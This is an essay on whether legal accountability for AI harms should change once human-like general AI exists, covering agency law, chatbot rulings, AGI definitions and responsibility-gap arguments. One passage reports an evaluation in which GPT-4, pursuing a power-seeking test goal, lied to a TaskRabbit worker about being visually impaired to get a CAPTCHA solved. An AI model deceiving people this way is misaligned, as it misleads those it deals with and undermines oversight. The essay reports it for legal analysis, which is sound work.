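# Should accountability rules change once human-like general AI exists?

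## How the law now assigns responsibility for what AI does

In law, an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a thing, like a car. It owns no money, and nobody can sue, fine or imprison it. When an AI system harms someone, courts look for a human being or a company to hold responsible, perhaps whoever built the system or put it to work. Under this rule, called human-centred accountability, only people and organisations made up of people answer for what AI does. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether to keep the rule once AGI exists, especially AGI that talks, thinks and acts much as people do. Their dispute draws on older legal ideas, most of them unrelated to computers.

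The word "responsible" can refer to at least four things: causation, moral responsibility, liability and accountability. Suppose a bakery's delivery van backs through a neighbour's garden wall. The van is responsible in the sense that it caused the damage, as a falling tree could have. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame or praise, whatever the law says. A driver who was reading his phone deserves some blame, unlike one who fainted without warning. Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or to undergo punishment for it. If the driver was careless, the bakery will usually have to pay for a new wall, even if its owner did nothing wrong. Accountability is being required to explain one's conduct to others and to bear consequences for it. The bakery's owner is accountable if he has to explain to the neighbour what happened and face the neighbour's anger.

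These can easily occur separately. An insurer can pay for the wall without anyone explaining what happened, and a driver can deserve blame for a near miss that gives nobody a legal claim.

If software drives the van instead, the van has still caused the damage and the neighbour still wants the wall fixed, but there is no human driver, who would have been the most obvious person to blame.

### Persons and things

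Most legal systems, including those of the United States, Canada and Europe, distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which hold neither. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, trace this distinction back to ancient Rome and the early common law, and report that AI counts as an object wherever the law has ruled on the matter. When an object does harm, lawyers attribute the harm to a subject. For example, a dog's owner pays for its bite, sometimes under strict liability, which applies even when no one was careless, and a car's manufacturer pays for its bad brakes. If no subject is responsible, the harm is treated as an act of God and the victim bears the loss.

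A lawsuit can name goods as a party without giving them legal standing. The casks in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1828, had none. Alexander and colleagues explain that a suit against goods is a way to settle who may have them when the owner is absent or unknown.

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. It can be a natural person, which is a human being, or a juristic person, which is an entity the law creates, such as a company. Alexander and colleagues call juristic persons "fictional", in the old sense of "made" rather than "imaginary", and say that the law recognises natural persons but creates juristic ones. A legislature can end a company's existence by passing a law, but not a human being's.

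Courts hold companies liable every day, even though a company has no mind and cannot intend or regret anything, so having a mind is not a condition of being liable. Courts treat what directors and employees do in the course of business as the company's own acts, and the company pays from its own assets. Its owners ordinarily lose only what they put in, a rule known as limited liability. If the bakery is a company, it has a bank account and people who can get the brakes checked once paying for damaged walls becomes expensive. As the law now stands, a program has no bank account and no such people inside it.

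### From the machine's act to a human payer

A victim who wants compensation has to connect what the machine did to a legal person, and there may be several candidates. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by an American law firm, covers AI agents, which are systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no supervision. It lists as candidates the developer who trained the model, the vendor who packaged it, the business that switched it on and gave it access to accounts, and the employee who set it running, sometimes without telling anyone. No US federal statute yet deals specifically with liability for AI agents, so for now claims go through general rules, though a Senate bill announced in October 2026 would change that.

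Negligence means harming someone to whom one owes a duty of care by failing to take reasonable care. Courts judge what people did beforehand rather than the software's conduct. They would consider, for example, whether the bakery ignored a warning not to run the van in fog, or whether the developer released the driving software after tests in which it repeatedly failed to detect low walls. If everybody took reasonable care and the wall fell anyway, the neighbour has no claim in negligence.

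Product liability can fill some of that gap. In many places the maker of a defective product is strictly liable for the harm the defect causes, so the neighbour need not prove that the maker was careless. She must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect brought down the wall. If the defect is in software, a court may first have to decide whether a program counts as a "product" at all, because the older law dealt with physical goods such as chairs and water heaters.

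Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong done by someone else, such as when a bakery pays for harm caused by its careless driver. The doctrine is hard to apply to software because it requires a wrong, and in law only a person can commit one. A program that steers into a wall has not been careless in the legal sense. The doctrine still matters where one company acts for another. Dickinson Wright reports that in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that the vendor of AI hiring software, rather than the software itself, was the employer's agent and therefore liable for discrimination.

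A business can be liable for breaking a contract even if it wasn't at fault. If a bakery promised a café bread by seven and its van ends up in a neighbour's flower bed instead, the bakery has broken its promise whether a person or an AI was driving. A business can also be bound by a contract that its software made. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which contracts formed by "electronic agents" can bind the people who use them even if no human reviewed the deal. If a bakery's ordering system accepts a mill's terms for flour, the bakery has probably bought the flour. The companies behind an AI system also use contracts to shift losses among themselves. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI provider whose terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause settles who pays between the provider and the customer,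 but it doesn't bind the neighbour, who never agreed to it.

### Why a program is an instrument and not an agent

The terms "electronic agent" and "AI agent" are misleading because an agent in the common law is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is the standard American statement of these rules. Courts consult it, although it is not legislation. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a comment in the Restatement that "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent"; programs are instruments of whoever uses them.

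Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give two reasons why software does not fit agency law. First, agency rests on mutual consent, and a program cannot consent. Second, agency law relies on penalties to deter agents from misconduct. A human agent knows that if she exceeds her authority, she may lose her pay, be personally bound by the deal, or owe punitive damages. Software has no such awareness, so the penalties do not deter it.

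In practice, treating programs as instruments rather than agents hurts companies. A principal answers only for acts within the agent's authority, whether the principal actually gave that authority or merely led outsiders to believe it had. If programs were agents, a company could argue that its program had exceeded its instructions and that the company was therefore not bound. The user of an instrument has no such excuse. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, makes much the same point, that agency stops being useful exactly where AI is fastest, most autonomous and most opaque.

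Kolt points out that the Restatement's comment includes the words "at present", which leave room for a different rule as the technology changes, and that it cites only one article in support and leaves out earlier scholarship on the other side. He still describes the instrument view as the apparent consensus. Some scholars reject that view, arguing that agency law has always dealt with intelligent helpers who use their discretion and sometimes defy instructions. Others think that treating programs as agents would only add confusion. One possible compromise is to treat agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for applying agency law strengthens as AI systems become more autonomous.

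### Two rulings on chatbots

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada came close to arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could buy a ticket first and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied between the two flights. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out requests after travel.

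Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website. He found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care, it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on a false statement and lost money as a result. A customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

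Commentators have paid a lot of attention to this small award. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow academic lawyers a few days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, which seems fair. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The defence also did little to test anything specific to AI, since an airline would still be responsible if its telephone staff misstated the refund rules.

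*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months intensely using Character.AI, an app on which people converse with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. She alleged that her son had become addicted to chatbots modelled on characters from *Game of Thrones*, that many of the app's characters insisted they were real people, and that he was messaging one of them moments before he died. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before trial. At that stage a judge takes the allegations as true, so the court had not yet tested them.

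Nobody argued that the chatbot should be held responsible for the death. The main defence was that its output was speech, which the app's users had a constitutional right to receive. The court allowed the company to invoke its users' rights but was not prepared, so early in the case, to hold that the output was speech. The court added in a footnote that the chatbot is not a "person" and has no rights of its own under the Bill of Rights.

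The company also argued that the app was a service and not a product. The court held that ideas and expressions are not products, but that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, such as the lack of any check on users' ages and the human mannerisms programmed into the characters. The defendants also argued that they had owed the boy no duty of care. The court held that they had, because by releasing the app they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. It also let the claims against Google proceed, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component, and dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

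No court decided whether the app was defective. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *Garcia* therefore shows that a product liability claim against a chatbot's maker can survive an early attempt to dismiss it, but not that such a claim would win at trial.

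### What human-centred accountability assumes

All of these rules work only under certain conditions, one of which is that the victim can find some person behind the machine. That was easy for Moffatt, who had bought a ticket on an airline's own website, and it is easy for the neighbour if the van has the bakery's name on its side.

The law also assumes that this person could have prevented the harm. The duty in *Garcia* depended on a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that AI systems can act in ways their developers did not program and could not entirely foresee, which somewhat weakens this assumption. Where the assumption fails altogether, some philosophers and lawyers speak of a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person seems to be fairly to blame.

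The person must also be able to pay. Air Canada can pay C$812, but a one-van bakery may not be able to pay to rebuild a house. If the bakery is a company, limited liability will usually protect its owner's savings. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it has too little money to cover the harm.

The last assumption is that people who have to pay will take more care. Both cases offer weak evidence for this. Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the chatbot's error so that it could correct it, but that was in response to a complaint, a year before the ruling. After a series of lawsuits, Character.AI announced safety features for teenagers and later barred under-18s from open-ended chat, JURIST reports. The lawsuits also brought a great deal of bad publicity, so it is hard to know whether the company acted because of the lawsuits or the publicity.

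## What would count as AI that talks, thinks and acts like people

Suppose a legislature passed a law that changed who is liable for harm caused by AI "once artificial general intelligence exists". If the bakery's driverless van then knocked down another wall, the judge would first have to decide whether AGI existed on the day of the accident. Researchers and companies define AGI in several ways, and in late 2026 the judge's answer would depend on which one the legislature had picked.

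### Four definitions of AGI

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A judge applying this definition could at least count the kinds of paid work that AI does better than people. But Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A fall in bookkeepers' pay could therefore move the threshold even if the AI had not changed.

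Morris and colleagues (2023), at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, grade AI systems by level instead of setting a single threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise the levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Emerging AGI", the level that AI had reached in about 2024, is below all of these. The same levels apply to narrow systems, so AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a Virtuoso at that one task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think generality should have levels too, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria. Under either scheme, a legislature would still have to choose the level at which the law changes.

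*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to offering a measurement. It defines AGI as AI that matches the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its method is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results, and it adapts the same kinds of test for machines. The tests cover ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 counts as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57.

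The total can mislead. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. A system with no marks for memory storage and full marks for everything else would score 90, despite having what Hendrycks and colleagues call a form of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything new between sessions is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the related criticism that adding up the scores lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total, which is good research practice, but a court would still need to know which combinations of scores qualify.

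In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue for giving AGI some legal rights. They start from OpenAI's definition of AGI and add that the system must be at least as capable as a human of pursuing high-level goals through complex plans over long periods. They define AGI only by what it can do, so it does not have to be conscious. This definition suits courts, which can hear evidence about what a system did but have no test for whether it feels anything.

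These definitions differ on whether an AGI must be able to act on its own. OpenAI, Salib and Goldstein require it. Calderonio surveys older definitions in *The Start Button Problem* (2025) and finds that most combine generality with some kind of agency. Hendrycks and colleagues omit this requirement, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes, and do not state whether answering on request is enough. A system might score 100 on their scale and still do nothing until somebody typed a question. This is probably the most important difference between the definitions for liability, since whoever typed the question is an obvious person to hold responsible.

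### Whether AGI already exists

Four academics, led by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that human-like general AI already exists. According to Erika Johnson's summary of their essay for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving, and the highest is revolutionary discovery, which very few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that language models have reached the first two. On conversation, judges in a 2025 experiment who chatted by text judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the actual humans to be.

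Chen and colleagues mainly argue that it is fair to judge machines' intelligence from behaviour, because people judge one another's that way. No human can do everything, so an AGI need not either. They also accept, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports, that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary, which is a bigger problem for drafting statutes than for philosophy.

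Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that high test scores are poor evidence of flexible competence in the real world. They describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The models often gave the same ratings as people but used different criteria, and they tended to be confident when there was little evidence and people held back. They also played down AI's mathematical results as the rapid recombination of known techniques. That claim has held up badly, though their doubts about reliability have held up better. According to Mondaq's *The Hornet Guide To AGI And AI Risk*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal model had produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Whether they can is one of the seven Millennium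 Prize problems, and the proof had not yet been peer reviewed when the guide was written.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the Daily Nous article, raised an older objection that a big enough table of stored answers could in principle pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. He seems right that behaviour alone doesn't prove intelligence. Whether a system is intelligent hardly matters for compensation, because the damage it causes costs the same to repair either way, but it could matter for blame.

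The dispute intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Both men's companies stand to gain if customers believe this. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first.

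The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing OpenAI's definition. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent's score was 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its own model Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. GPT-6 Astra, the model Brockman had in mind, reached about 21%. The top score rose sixteenfold in 13 months, but it is still below the "most" in OpenAI's definition, and the index covers only freelance projects that can be done remotely, which excludes work such as nursing and plumbing.

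Another test, ARC-AGI-3, measures how well AI systems adapt to unfamiliar puzzle environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to the foundation's results as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so a law with a pass mark of, say, 90% would also have to specify the setup. The foundation had said in September that it was not calling the earlier Astra model AGI, despite the progress.

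Kelly and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, wrote 544 questions that people find easy for *Humanity's First Exam*, basing them on questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when they counted only questions that a model got right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. They argue that ordinary tests measure the best a model can do and hide the worst. The worst matters more for accident law, because a van that detects nearly every wall will still hit some.

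On this evidence, AGI exists by the standard of Chen and colleagues but not yet by the standard in OpenAI's charter. Even if Chen and colleagues are right, their conclusion has fewer legal implications than one might expect. According to a Daily Nous commenter who quotes and summarises passages from their work, they write that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but isn't required for intelligence. They compare current models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when somebody asked.

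### Talking, thinking and acting separately

A system can talk like a person without acting like one. Calderonio describes a test in which the Alignment Research Center gave GPT-4 access to a server and a web browser, and the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. When the model faced a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, the researchers suggested hiring someone through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason about this, GPT-4 wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

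GPT-4 talked well enough to fool the worker, but it needed people to suggest the plan and to prompt it at the awkward moment. The researchers also found that it could not copy itself or resist shutdown. It is harder to say whether it thought like a person, though it did write down a reason for lying before it lied. Later models need much less help, but an AI can still talk, think or act like a person without doing all three, and each affects a different part of the law.

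Human-like talk affects whom people trust and blame. Gary Marcus, one of the three critics of Chen and colleagues, says in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that language models prey on the "Eliza effect". The term, named after a twentieth-century chatbot, refers to people's habit of treating programs as if they had human abilities. Bryson (2026) argues in the lecture slides *Limits of Autonomy* that businesses exploit this habit. A customer may believe false things a friendly chatbot tells him, as Moffatt believed Air Canada's. He may also get angry with the chatbot and forget about the company that chose it. An opinion piece in Undark (2026) warns that granting personhood to persuasive but unaccountable systems would create actors "whose harms are everyone's problem but nobody's fault".

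This calls for fairly small legal changes. A legislature could require companies to disclose when a customer is talking to a machine. It could also restrict human mannerisms like those in the *Garcia* case, at least in products for children. Neither would change who pays, because a company still provides the chatbot, however persuasive it is.

A system that thinks like a person raises a problem about intent, because many legal wrongs depend on someone's state of mind. Fraud, for example, generally requires a false statement by someone who knows it is false or doesn't care whether it is true. If a business's AI agent lied to a supplier as GPT-4 lied to the worker, a court might find that no human at the business knew about the lie. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that the apparent intentions of language models are derived and not the models' own. If so, the software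 has no guilty mind either. A legislature could respond by changing whose knowledge counts, perhaps by treating what an agent "knew" as known to its company.

Lawmakers can also avoid the question of machine intent. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that recent AI safety statutes in California and New York refer to the risk of AI models doing things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them. A court applying that wording can identify the harm without deciding whether the machine meant it. Negligence law depends on what people could have foreseen, and that test may come to seem incomplete if a system can predict the results of its own plans better than its developer can.

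Whether an AI acts like a person matters for supervision and control. The bakery's van doesn't need to talk or think like a person to drive through town unsupervised. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that driverless vehicles have to make split-second decisions without consulting anyone, so people lose some control. A duty to disclose that the driver is a machine would not protect the neighbour's wall or pay for its repair. The relevant rules cover who must monitor the van, who must be able to stop it, and who pays if nobody could have stopped it in time. These rules matter much less for an oracle, however clever, because a person still decides what to do with its answers.

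Some philosophers would say that even the van does not really act. Calderonio imagines a fully automatic car factory in which a person presses a start button, the robots find that a part is missing, and they redesign the car to do without it. He admits that holding that person responsible for everything that follows may be too much. But he denies that the robots decided anything, since they only ran a program that made them adaptable. He may be right about the word "decide", but rules about supervision are still needed because the person at the button could not foresee or control the redesign.

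### A single date or a sliding scale

Salib and Goldstein expect rules designed to hold humans accountable to fail once AI can operate without human oversight, which they equate with the arrival of AGI. But the two could easily come at different times. A company could supervise an AGI constantly, or let a much less capable program manage a bank account unsupervised. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that might arrive before or after AGI, including AI that could run indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its own existence. Victims of such a system might have no operator to sue, whatever its AGI score out of 100, so a law that took effect only once AGI existed could come too late.

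There has already been one real attempt at an AGI trigger, in a contract that gave Microsoft exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). In February 2026, the companies confirmed that the definition and the process were unchanged, according to Willison, a software developer who has traced the clause's history. They dropped the clause two months later, about four months before Brockman announced the AGI era. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

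The companies may have had other commercial reasons to renegotiate, so this doesn't prove that the trigger was unworkable. But a trigger would be harder to apply in a statute than in the contract, because the statute would cover every developer. A developer that faced heavier duties after AGI would have a strong reason to deny that its product qualified, even if its president had told reporters that it did.

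A single date does have advantages. Everyone knows when the rules change, so businesses and insurers can prepare. Some legal changes also can't happen by degrees, since an AI system either can own a bank account or can't. But a legislature could make that kind of change without deciding what AGI is. A group of people legally becomes a company when somebody files the papers, however company-like the group was before. A legislature that wanted to give AI systems some legal status could use registration too.

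The alternative is to vary the rules with the degree of autonomy. Engineering has a precedent in the standard levels of driving automation, on which Morris and colleagues modeled their levels of AGI, according to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Suppose the bakery uses software to order flour. If an employee approves every order, the present rules may be good enough. If the software places orders by itself and the employee reads a weekly summary, the law could require a spending limit and a record of what the software did. If nobody checks, the law could require insurance or make the bakery strictly liable.

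Degrees of autonomy would also cause disputes. One bakery might closely supervise the same software that another ignores, so the rules would have to depend on how a business uses a system, not on the model itself. A business might also fake supervision by paying someone to click "approve" 900 times a day, and a court would then have to decide whether that person had the time and information to refuse. Courts are used to such questions because negligence cases often depend on whether somebody supervised properly, but they have no comparable experience of deciding whether a machine is generally intelligent. Mistakes would also do less damage under a sliding scale. A court that misjudged the bakery's software by one step would get one duty wrong, whereas a mistake about whether AGI existed could put every case under the wrong rules. For duties of care, at least, the sliding scale looks like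 the better choice.

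## Why rules that look only to people might stop working

Critics of rules that hold only people accountable doubt that there will always be someone who could have prevented the harm an AI causes and whom the victim can find afterwards. Their arguments vary in strength, and some apply equally to software far simpler than AGI.

### Blame without knowledge or control

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. Matthias starts from the old condition that people deserve blame only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets this condition. The operator knows from the manual what the machine will do, so she is in control as long as it behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, the person who lit a candle is responsible if it burns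 a house down in the normal way, but the candle's maker is responsible if it explodes.

A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office tower lift that adjusts itself to the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer chose a sound learning method, but the lift has since changed its own settings, and nobody at the factory could have predicted that wait. Such a system learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of the design. Inspecting it would not help much, because a neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers, not a list of rules. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over the lift to deserve the blame. Society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face this gap in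 responsibility.

Three years later, the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in his paper *Killer Robots*. Suppose such a weapon bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to blame the programmer, who could not foresee the decision, or the commander, who did not make it, and that punishing the weapon makes no sense. He concluded that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths.

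Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four gaps. He described the culpability gap, which arises when, for example, a driverless car causes an avoidable crash and everyone involved has a good excuse. A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their decisions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why the software diagnosed cancer. A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens. For example, some American states hired private contractors to automate welfare payments, and the contractors could not or would not say why their systems had made mistakes. The doctor and the officials may be blameless but still owe an explanation they cannot give. An active responsibility gap arises when engineers and managers don't realise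 they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the training or the will to carry it out.

None of this requires AGI. Matthias's other examples include a toy dog, and he says his argument doesn't depend on whether the machine is really intelligent. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that big bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before AI, because so many people contributed to each decision. Human-like ability probably widens the culpability gap, since a system that can do more can surprise its maker in more ways. Its effect on the gaps in explanation is less clear, because AI that talks can offer reasons, which a lift can't, but those reasons may be false.

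### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

People who sell or switch on a machine they cannot predict can answer for that choice, even if they could not foresee the particular harm. Negligence law already works roughly like this. A bakery has to foresee only that its van may well hit a wall, not which wall. Matthias partly concedes the point in his footnotes. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings, and that society as a whole decides to accept some risky technology for its benefits. But he adds that there may have been no safer system to choose.

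This reply closes most of the gap, but not all. If the bakery tested its van thoroughly and the van then did something the tests gave no sign of, the decision to run it was reasonable, and blaming the baker seems unfair.

Perhaps it is no great loss if nobody can be blamed for some AI failures. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that people accept this as long as the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms, provided that failures are as rare as the technology allows and the risk to each person is as small as possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes we already know what reasonable care means for a learning machine. Engineers know what it means for a bridge, but lawyers are still arguing about what it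 means for machines that learn. The objection is fair, but it is a reason to write the standards rather than to think that nobody can.

Other philosophers are more dismissive of the problem. Daniel Tigard (2021) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap, because the ways people hold one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new kinds of machine. People can, for example, correct a harmful system and demand better in future without first finding someone who deserves to suffer. Peter Königs (2022) doubts that gaps are a serious problem even where they occur, since existing institutions can deal with the consequences. Nyholm and Lang, writing about opaque medical AI, however, accept that the gaps are real and serious. They propose that the people involved should volunteer to take some responsibility for harms that are not, strictly speaking, their fault.

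The main legal weakness of Matthias's argument is that he mostly treats moral responsibility and liability as one thing, as he admits in his first footnote. Under strict liability, victims can be compensated even when there is a gap in blame. The gap matters more in criminal law, where serious offences usually require a guilty mind. It also matters to victims who want someone to condemn, and who may settle for a scapegoat. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which assumes that there are people to hold to account.

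### A theorem that tries to prove the gap

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) try to express the argument about knowledge and control mathematically. Their model is a network of people and AI agents, with an arrow wherever one participant's output influences another. The theorem uses two scores for each AI agent, both from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is the share of the agent's actions that its human supervisor would not have approved. Epistemic autonomy measures how independent the agent's beliefs are of the supervisor's. Their product is the agent's compound autonomy, roughly the share of its behaviour that is both its own doing and unpredictable to everyone else.

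The theorem applies only if some of the arrows form a loop that includes both people and AI. The bakery's manager and two AI agents form such a loop if one agent forecasts sales, the manager sets prices after reading the forecast, the second agent orders flour to suit the prices, and the forecast then adjusts to the orders. If people only review what an AI produces and then act, with no feedback to the AI, the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the AI is.

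Tibebu and Shemtaga then lay down four conditions for dividing up responsibility for an outcome:

- Nobody bears any responsibility without having helped to cause the outcome.
- Nobody's share is greater than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
- At least one participant's share is above some minimum.
- The shares add up to 100%.

In the proof, *n* is the number of participants in the smallest such loop, and *A* is the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop. Some outcomes arise only from the workings of the loop, so only its members can bear responsibility for them. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member, human or AI, can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*, because every prediction depends on the unpredictable behaviour of at least one AI agent. No member's share of responsibility can therefore exceed 1 − *A*, and the shares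 together cannot exceed *n*(1 − *A*). The shares have to add up to 1, which is impossible if *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold, called the "accountability horizon", is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.667 for three and 0.9 for ten.

In an invented hospital example, a doctor and two AI agents form a loop. The diagnostic agent scores 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 and the agent that recommends treatments scores 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. The lower score is far below 0.667, so the theorem doesn't prevent all the responsibility from being assigned. In an invented trading firm, also with a loop of three, *A* is 0.621. Each member can then bear at most 37.9% of the responsibility, or 113.7% in total, which is barely enough to cover all of it. If *A* rises to 0.700, each can bear at most 30%, or 90% in total, so nobody bears the remaining 10%.

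This result depends very little on AI. If three members of a human committee each had a 30% chance of foreseeing an accident, their shares of responsibility couldn't add up to more than 90% either. Or suppose a man loads one of the six chambers of a revolver, spins the cylinder, and fires at a stranger, who dies. He could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so the second condition caps his responsibility at about 17%. Nobody else helped to cause the death, so the other 83% can't be assigned to anyone. But he is obviously fully responsible. The probability of a harm and a person's share of responsibility for it are different quantities. The theorem produces its gap by using one as a ceiling on the other, and to that extent its conditions already assume the conclusion.

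The part of the theorem specific to AI, the claim that autonomy limits foresight, is also doubtful. Somebody who can't predict an agent's choices may still predict an outcome that most of those choices would lead to. Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that an acceptable division of responsibility always exists below the threshold. But being below the threshold guarantees only that the ceilings on foresight are high enough, and people's actual foresight may fall short of those ceilings. They fill this gap in the proof by assuming that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 1, which is what they needed to show. Their further claim that transparency cannot help while autonomy stays fixed is true more or less by definition, since the model counts anything that makes an agent more predictable as a reduction in its autonomy. Their simulations of 3,000 random networks matched the formula, but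 as they say, this checks that the mathematics is consistent, not that real systems behave like the model.

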